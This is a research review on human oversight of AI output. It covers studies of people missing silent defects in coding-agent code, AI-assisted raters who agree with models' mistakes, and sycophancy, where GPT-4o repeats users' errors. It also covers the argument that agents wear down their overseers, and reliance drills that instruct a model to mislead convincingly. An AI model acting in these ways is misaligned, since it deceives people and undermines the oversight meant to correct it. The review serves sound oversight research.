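Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills work with a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements, which the researchers call a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

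One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 65 cases they did more than the compulsory check, but in 23 of those they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In another 40, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Five times, a participant had that evidence on the screen and did not realise what it meant, much like the Berlin students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

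Most of the failures therefore came from testing the wrong thing, so a course that only told programmers to check more would not have helped much. Programming skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better or worse than people who rarely did.

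The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a task about overlapping classes, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### Results between the rounds

Participants did the six tasks in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind in each round. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second.

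| Participants who | Round one (36 defects) | Round two (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect by this route | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants checked about as often in both rounds, but in the second they understood the results better and may also have chosen better tests. The improvement in fixing defects remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. Suspicion alone cannot explain the improvement, since a programmer has to find a bug before she can fix it. Suspicion may still have led participants to spend time on code that was already correct, and the paper does not report how often they made correct code worse.

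Every participant had practiced on three tasks before the second round, so they already knew the interface, the agent and the style of the tasks. No group did the second round without first seeing its results, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from practice and how much from feedback.

The feedback may also have taught participants more about the experiment than about coding agents. One said that failing a task suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". That was a sound conclusion in a laboratory where the agent's first attempt was wrong on four of the six tasks, but would be less useful in a job where the agent is usually right. A better study would show the results to only half of the participants and test everyone again some weeks later, during ordinary work.

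### One correct task later

Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that seeing the agent fail openly made people more alert when checking its next piece of work, and that a single success was enough to undo this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between.

If so, the effect was much briefer than in the Berlin life-support simulator, where students kept checking thoroughly for two hours after an early failure. But the evidence is weak, because the 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is also hard to interpret, because everyone had already seen a visible failure before the second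 round began.

A burst of alertness wearing off also would not explain the pattern by itself, because the catch rate should then have returned to about 39%, and one in 11 is far below that. The published counts are slightly inconsistent too, since 40% of 35 is 14 defects, but the two groups' catches, 12 and one, add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group caught two of 11, and chance becomes a more plausible explanation for the gap.

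### Confident reviewers

After each task, participants rated how sure they were that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed after they saw their first-round results, going from 4.17 to 4.09. An employer who sent only the cases reviewers were unsure about to a second reviewer would miss most of these defects.

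People judged their own thoroughness somewhat more accurately. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Those ratings may have reflected real effort. Across all participants, silent-defect tasks took 10.8 minutes when people recognised the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

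A larger experiment found the same overconfidence in a simpler task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. Some researchers hope that programmers can review these short statements instead of the whole program.

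The mistakes can be hard to see. For example, one function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model's assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it also skipped every pair of equal numbers. Given a list with two threes, the function would correctly report a close pair, but the assertion would raise an error.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.6, so the programmers could barely tell the two apart. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases.

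Explanations in plain English did not help overall. When an explanation was inaccurate or incomplete, programmers were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99) and less accurate than with a good one. Reviewers may check a fluent comment instead of the code it describes.

### When AI helps the reviewer

If people cannot check an AI's work unaided, another AI might help them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions like those that people overseeing AI have to answer. For example, raters judged whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. The answer to each question was the most common answer among three raters.

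The researchers compared unaided raters with raters given one of two kinds of help. Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. Google's Gemini split the question into smaller parts, filled in the answers with high confidence and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how often raters were right on questions that the same model, working alone, had answered correctly and on those it had not. The figures for questions the model got right are calculated from the paper's other percentages.

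| Raters' accuracy | Unaided | With Sonnet's candidates | Unaided | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where that model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Where that model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with Sonnet's help correctly answered far fewer of the questions that Sonnet alone got wrong. Of roughly 1,370 such questions, unaided raters answered about 500 correctly, and raters with Sonnet's help about 280. The help made people more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong.

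A rough d', calculated in the same way as for the trainee radiologists, was about 0.4 for unaided raters. It was about the same for raters given Gemini's subtasks, so they had mainly become more willing to agree. It was about 0.2 for raters given Sonnet's candidates, which suggests that their judgement also got worse.

Offering alternatives did not make people weigh them. On one set of questions about deception, raters could not see which candidate was Sonnet's top choice. When that candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one. Gemini left raters little to do; on questions about cultural knowledge, it had filled in 96% of the subtasks before they started.

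Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational, so they do not establish that the help caused the changes. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so a bad result may be due to the model rather than the method. And they chose questions that models often get wrong, so the balance would look better on work that AI usually gets right.

The unaided raters were sometimes right when Sonnet was wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried many automatic rules for choosing between human and model, mostly based on how confident each was. On average, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse than using whichever of the two was better overall.

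### Four weeks of help with the news

People might learn from an AI assistant and need it less over time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this over four weeks with 67 people, who judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fabricated. In each of three sessions, participants rated four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that presented evidence, and rated them again. They then judged new items without help.

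The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But on the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The decline came almost entirely from fabricated items, which participants increasingly took for real. If they had only become more trusting, they should also have recognised more of the real items. They did not, so they seem to have become worse at telling real items from fabricated ones.

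The damage may have been temporary. People's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, a difference that chance could explain. Rani and colleagues suggest that people grew tired or came to depend on the chatbot within a session, then partly recovered before the next one. No group did the same sessions without AI, so boredom with the task could also have contributed. The study used only 49 news items, and a few difficult fakes in the last session could account for part of the fall.

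Participants were poor judges of what they had learned. The researchers classified 27% of them as initially sceptical but later convinced that the AI was teaching them. The chatbot's advice was unusually accurate because the researchers had removed the items it misclassified. The experiment therefore tested what people can do after relying on an accurate chatbot, but not whether they would have caught its mistakes.

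### Lessons on how chatbots fail

Teaching people directly about the weaknesses of language models has had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school-leavers eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Nineteen of the students first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it. The others read only a short introduction.

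Students who read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few students, the text might also have cut the rate by as much as 27 points. The text more clearly did harm, because students who had read it rejected 36.8% of ChatGPT's correct answers, almost twice the 19.1% in the other group. Their d' was about 0.4, compared with 0.7, so the text apparently made them more suspicious without helping them tell wrong answers from correct ones.

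A longer lesson with practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop attended by 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils discussed faulty answers from a language model, predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it and revised it. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who had not attended solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

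Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils, and were only slightly less willing to accept the good ones. When they used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

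The workshop may have worked because pupils practised judging answers instead of only reading about errors. But the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this, and the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues did not test anyone again after the two days.

Language models tend to agree with what a user already believes, which is called sycophancy, so the reviewer is sometimes the source of the model's error. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then give a final answer. GPT-4o recommended more wrong items to people who had put more wrong items in their first ranking.

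Halfway through the study, all participants watched a video about AI and sycophancy. Some then learned general advice on writing prompts, while others learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence. After the second kind of training, GPT-4o was less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position on its own list. But it repeated just as many of the wrong items, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The group given this training had also started with more copying than the other group, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal.

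If a reviewer shows a chatbot her own answer before asking it to check a conclusion, the chatbot may repeat her mistake and offer a justification for it, and this training did not prevent that.

### Seeing errors and using the tool

Showing people an AI's failures could also put them off using it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

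The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had seen should have valued the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents. People lowered their bids as the errors increased, but by much too little, and they undervalued the best tool the most. Some may have bid low because they had to write the prompt and doubted they could do it well.

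Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people from using a tool more than failures on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at easy things is harder to predict, but the bids did not differ significantly between the two. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not the ability to catch its errors. A trainer who includes failures in a course should still expect some people to use the tool a little less, whether or not they get better at checking it.

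### Real and AI-generated pictures

Intelligence analysts have to decide whether a picture shows something that happened. This requires judging where the picture came from, which is a different skill from checking whether an AI's answer is right. An AI-written report can be accurate, and a reviewer who knows that a machine wrote it doesn't thereby know which sentences, if any, are false. The training is still of interest because researchers measured both kinds of mistake, accepting fake pictures and rejecting real ones.

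*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 32 analysts working for the US government. Each analyst judged whether 40 pictures were real or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute training session, and then judged 40 other pictures. The session showed 50 AI-generated pictures and seven real ones, and pointed out signs of AI generation such as waxy skin, garbled lettering and impossible objects. The real pictures also had flaws, such as marks left by file compression, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove a picture is fake.

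The paper reports that analysts' accuracy rose nine percentage points from 72%, mostly because the share of real pictures they recognised as real increased by 14 points. That would be striking, since earlier courses had often made people distrust real photographs. Matthew Groh, who gave the training, describes that danger in Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026): "Now you're just leading everyone to think everything's fake."

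However, the calculation behind those figures does not isolate the effect of the training. Half of the analysts saw picture set A before the session and set B after it, and the others saw them in the opposite order. The paper treats the difference between the two groups' improvements as the effect of the training. But both groups had the training, so subtracting one improvement from the other cancels out its effect, and the difference mainly reflects which set was easier.

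Averaging the two groups' improvements gives a better estimate. Calculated from the paper's results, the average gain is about five or six points overall, with roughly eight for AI-generated pictures and three for real ones. The paper's separate analysis of d' averages the groups this way and shows a gain of 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance. The training therefore seems to have helped analysts tell the two kinds apart without making them reject more real pictures, and to have helped more with the AI-generated pictures than with the real ones.

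Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts immediately after the session and had no untrained group for comparison, so practice on the first 40 pictures may have contributed to the result. The lesson may also become outdated quickly. A pharmacist can use knowledge of dangerous doses for years, but the makers of image generators are trying to remove the flaws that the analysts learned to spot.

### Agents that wear down their overseers

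In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising an agent gradually erodes the abilities the supervisor needs, and they mainly blame how companies build and deploy agents. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, then interrupts to ask for permission. After enough of these requests, people approve them without reading them. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

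According to the paper, this could also make the agents worse. Developers use people's approval as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents, but a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly. Training can then reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which are harder to question, and the next supervisor checks even less.

For training, Mitchell and her co-authors recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, learn what kinds of error to expect and learn to notice when their attention is slipping. They also propose planting errors for reviewers to catch, a drill that other researchers have studied in workplaces. Besides training, they want developers to build agents that make people record their own view first, group related actions for review and ask people only for decisions that need human judgement. Employers would add breaks, rotate staff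 and stop rewarding sheer volume.

One of the three objections they answer is that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence is more mixed than they suggest. People in the news experiment seem to have partly recovered between sessions, and the programmers who delegated most to agents were no worse at finding silent defects. Neither study followed people long enough to rule out a slow loss of skill.

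Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and her co-authors agree that both are needed, but argue that people must still have the energy and knowledge to use them, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The assertion experiment supports the second point, since poor explanations made programmers more confident, but it does not show that all such tools fail. A display listing requirements the automatic checks had not covered might have helped the people who tested the wrong thing, though nobody has tried it with them.

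The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. The paper replies that nobody has shown this will happen, that laws and safety rules require oversight now, and that developers often rely on human ratings to make systems behave well. The results of Shi and colleagues lend some support to the last point. Their assisted raters agreed with more of the model's mistakes, and a developer who trained a new model on those ratings would be rewarding it for repeating them.

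## Unannounced drills with planted errors

An employer who wants to know whether staff still check an AI's work can secretly put a mistake into it and see whether anyone notices. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call this a reliance drill and argue that it should become standard practice in risk management, but they do not test it. The most closely related large body of field evidence comes from the fake phishing emails that many organisations send to their own staff.

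### From a planted mistake to a debriefing

Hunter and colleagues' main example is a hospital where an AI drafts replies to patients' emails, and busy doctors can edit the drafts or send them unchanged.

The organisers first choose a mistake that matters but is not too obvious. In medicine, an error that could harm a patient matters because doctors usually give reliable advice, so the error makes the automated system's draft worse than what the doctor would have written. Where speed matters as much as accuracy, as in military surveillance, organisers might plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones reviewers miss.

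Someone can plant errors by editing the drafts by hand or by giving the AI a hidden instruction to mislead its user. The paper demonstrates the second method with GPT-4o Mini and an exam question about a breathless woman whose heart sounds indicate a hole in the heart. The model usually answers correctly, but when instructed to give a false answer as convincingly as possible, it diagnosed a narrowed valve and gave a plausible explanation.

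A surprise drill during ordinary work shows how people really behave, but the planted mistake could reach a patient. To prevent this, the hospital could set up the email system to send nothing during a drill. Most of these emails are not urgent, so a short delay should do little harm, and doctors could suspend the drills when an email needed an immediate answer.

In the drill, the AI adds a little false medical information to perhaps one email in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send one of these emails, the hospital flags her as possibly over-reliant. Afterwards, the organisers check that nobody has come to harm and debrief the doctor. The hospital starts with gentle correction, telling her at once what she missed. Someone who keeps missing errors might take a course on checklists and other ways to stay vigilant. If many doctors miss them, the hospital might add safeguards or, in an extreme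 case, stop using the AI.

This procedure measures over-reliance imperfectly, because a doctor who overlooks a wrong dose may not know the right one and so would have done no better alone. A doctor who rejects every draft passes every drill, so the hospital would also need to record how often doctors reject sound drafts.

Airports plant fake threats in at least one bag in a hundred. With a planted error in only one email in a thousand, a doctor who sends 30 AI-drafted emails a day would meet one about every seven weeks. Errors this rare will hardly change what she expects to find, so any lasting benefit would have to come from the debriefing.

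### Harm, morale and distrust

Giving a doctor false medical information could hurt somebody. Hunter and colleagues reply that a drill should be only as realistic as organisers can make it while still being able to stop it in time. Where doctors move between routine work and emergencies, a manager could secretly schedule drills during routine work. In nuclear command, misleading an operator is always too dangerous, so drills belong in a separate training environment. This is sensible, but it weakens the test because people have the most time to check during the quiet periods when drills are safest.

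Drills could also damage morale, because staff may feel anxious knowing their employer could trick them at any moment. The paper recommends monitoring employees' mental health and morale, which would reveal the damage but not prevent it.

A third worry is that staff will learn to distrust the AI too much, or will avoid the drills by using other AI tools that nobody monitors. Hunter and colleagues would use the debriefing to explain that staff should neither dismiss the AI nor trust it blindly. An explanation may not be enough, since the Estonian students who read a balanced text about ChatGPT rejected almost twice as many of its correct answers as those who did not.

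The paper outlines a trial that could measure this. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone and another with an AI's help. A third would have the same help, but the AI's advice on one or two unscored questions would be deliberately wrong, and the students would learn straight away whether they had been fooled. If the third group followed fewer of the AI's ordinary mistakes than the second, the drill would have reduced over-reliance. If its overall score was lower, the drill might have made students too suspicious of the AI.

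The paper also suggests an optional fourth group that would meet the planted errors without feedback, which would help show whether the errors or the feedback caused any effect. But the whole trial would take an hour, so it could not show whether the effect lasted until the next day, let alone through months of routine work.

### Fake phishing emails

A phishing email is meant to trick the recipient into opening a harmful attachment or typing a password into a fake website. In a simulated attack, the employer sends such an email to its own employees. Employees who fall for it usually land on a web page that explains their mistake. Hunter and colleagues regard reliance drills as a generalisation of this practice.

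Two large randomised trials give little support to showing people a training page after they fall for a fake phishing email. The earlier one, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, and the other half did not. The page explained the warning signs and offered a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional.

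The employees with training did worse. They took the dangerous step on about 4.6% of the emails they received (2,730 times), compared with 3.7% (2,155 times) for the others. The training may have made them feel protected. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the training page said that it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

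The later trial found a small benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of fake emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, in 2023. Employees who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the comparison group, an error message. On average across the ten emails, about 12% of the employees assigned to training clicked, compared with nearly 14% of the others, a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

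The choice of email mattered far more. A warning about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a message about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see the click rate fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything.

This is a reason to be careful with more favourable reports. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) credits simulated emails and immediate feedback with a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months, but acknowledges that its methods did not fully rule out other causes.

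Part of the problem in California was that few employees read the training through. More than half of the visits to the page lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive lesson later had about 19% lower odds of clicking than those who were offered one but didn't finish it, though people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with. The page also reached only employees who had just made a mistake. That was about one in ten in a typical month, although 56% clicked at least once during the study.

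UC San Diego Health also requires an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had completed it and how often they clicked. It is more likely that the course had little effect to begin with than that its effect lasted, but the study could not test this directly because nobody was exempt.

Because both trials sent fake emails to everyone, they could measure the added effect of showing a training page after a mistake, but not whether the fake emails themselves make people more careful.

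### A reminder the next morning

A shorter experiment helps explain why the training pages did so little. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. They varied what happened after someone entered a password. Some employees saw a training page immediately. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, which said that another mistake would mean compulsory training. The comparison group did not learn that they had failed a test.

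The table covers employees who fell for at least one of the emails.

| After a mistake | Employees | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Saw a training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Received a warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Received both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email, which contained no lesson about phishing, worked about as well as the training page, and adding the page to the warning made no significant difference. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, not the content of the training. In interviews, most employees who had failed repeatedly said they had not read the page, and those who had read it already knew its contents. They had made the mistake because they were rushing through their email.

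The warning came with notice to the employee's manager and the threat of a penalty, so some of its effect may have come from accountability rather than the reminder itself. Promising a box of chocolates for reporting fake emails had no measurable effect on reporting or detection.

If phishing training works mainly by making people alert, its effect should fade. Lain and colleagues suggest that this fading explains some of the conflict between studies. Training helped in the Swiss experiment, where the fake emails came roughly two weeks apart. It helped slightly in California, where they came about once a month. In the 15-month trial, they came about once every two months, and trained employees did worse. This pattern fits the explanation, but the trials took place in different organisations with different emails and training pages, and none varied the interval between emails to test it.

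Data from an American university are no more encouraging about lasting effects. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 19,341 employees who received fake emails in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one fake email, which opened a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Much of this gap is due to some people always being more likely to click.

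After allowing for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by training raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase was larger when the next email used similar tricks, which is where training should have helped most. Pages that explained how to report a suspicious email, or that described the emotions the attacker was exploiting, largely removed the increase. Because everyone who clicked saw a page, the study cannot show what would have happened without one.

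### From email to AI output

Phishing resembles AI oversight in that people must notice a rare bad item among many harmless ones while doing other work. The employees Lain and colleagues interviewed knew what phishing looked like, just as the pilots in the false-fire experiment knew that one warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Reliance drills may work better than fake phishing emails. Checking the AI's draft is part of a doctor's job, while checking email for fraud distracts most people from theirs. The results of a drill are also easier to interpret, because a doctor who handles an AI's draft has to send it, change it or reject it, whereas an employee who doesn't click on a fake email may have recognised it or never opened it. The hospital could also give feedback to doctors who catch the error, while phishing training normally reaches only those who fail.

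Drills are also harder when the errors have no common signs. Many phishing emails share signs that anyone can learn, such as a sender's address that does not match the name, but only somebody who knows the drug will recognise a wrong dose.

The planted errors may also differ from the AI's own. A model instructed to deceive as convincingly as possible might produce mistakes that are harder to catch than its ordinary ones, or just different in kind. As the Californian emails showed, the difficulty of the test can hide any effect of training. To compare results from month to month, a hospital should draw its planted errors at random from a fixed collection, ideally of mistakes the AI has made.

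The false sense of security in the 15-month trial could easily reappear. In the hospital example, the system stops a doctor from sending an email with a planted error. She might conclude that the hospital catches the AI's errors before they reach patients, although it can only stop the ones it planted. The debriefing should tell her plainly that nothing would have stopped a real error.

Phishing studies provide less evidence about distrust. During the 15-month trial, about 21,000 employees, including some who were not taking part, had a button for reporting suspicious emails. Besides the fake emails, they reported 7,191 others, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. People who look for attacks evidently raise many false alarms, but Lain and colleagues do not compare the false alarms of employees with and without training, so we cannot tell whether the training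 made people more suspicious of genuine email.

The evidence on morale is mildly reassuring. Most of the 25 employees interviewed in the Swiss experiment approved of the tests. But those 25 were volunteers from about 200 people invited, and their company had run such tests for years. During the 15-month trial, the company also cancelled one surprise test, a fake message impersonating a chief executive, because it caused so much confusion.

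Lain and colleagues suggest replacing some deceptive tests with announced drills, in which people receive an email labelled as a test and are asked to practise reporting it. They point out that fire drills developed in the same way, from surprise tests to scheduled exercises. An announced drill could remind people to check an AI's work without tricking them, but it would not show whether they check when they don't expect a test. A hospital could use announced drills for training and keep a smaller number of unannounced ones to measure whether staff check.

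### Eight out of ten

Suppose a reviewer catches eight of ten planted errors. Her catch rate in the drills is 80%, but her long-run rate could be quite different, because ten errors leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed catch rate and n the number of planted errors, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

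where z is 1.96. For eight out of ten, this gives a range of about 49% to 94%. The reviewer may miss half of all such errors or hardly any. For 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

Rankings based on so few errors mostly reflect chance. In a team of 20 reviewers who each catch 80% of errors in the long run, about two would be expected to catch all ten planted errors, and about two to catch six or fewer. A manager might reward the high scorers and send the low scorers on a course, although all 20 are equally good. In the next drills, the high scorers would probably do worse and the low scorers better, so the course would seem to have worked.

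Real differences between reviewers are also easy to miss when there are few planted errors. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors in the long run and another catches 60%, the weaker one has about a 22% chance of catching at least as many of ten planted errors as the stronger one. With 100 planted errors, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

If one email in a thousand contained a planted error, a doctor who sends 30 AI drafts a day, 220 days a year, would see six or seven planted errors a year. She would need about 15 years to see 100, and the hospital would have replaced the AI several times by then. Planting errors more often would get her to 100 sooner, but it would also take more time and give doctors a less accurate idea of how often the AI is wrong.

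A whole department's catch rate is much easier to measure. Fifty such doctors would meet about 330 planted errors a year between them, enough to estimate the rate to within about four percentage points. A hospital can therefore use drills to find out whether its doctors as a group are checking the AI's drafts, but it can't fairly use them to decide which doctor needs retraining, except when someone misses error after error. It can still reasonably tell a doctor about a single miss, as long as it treats the miss as a reminder and not as a grade.

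### What employers do and what the EU requires

Surprise tests are already routine in email security. Ho and colleagues note that the US health department recommends monthly phishing simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations, and specialist companies sell them as a service. Hunter and colleagues expect a similar market for reliance drills, with large organisations running their own and smaller ones hiring outsiders. They also think insurers might charge less to organisations that use the drills.

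Banks seem to be at an earlier stage with AI. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about employees who no longer notice the mistakes of models that are usually right. *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026) describes research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Australian bank CommBank that recommends "beneficial friction", steps that deliberately slow people down when they work with AI. These steps change how the work is organised but do not test whether employees catch errors.

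Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables human overseers to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much. The article does not require drills or set a minimum catch rate. Awareness is a modest goal, as Skitka's experiments showed.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment,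 education and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products.

The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the technical standards that will translate the law into working procedures, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Article 14 does not specify how a provider should show that overseers notice the system's errors, but those standards could.
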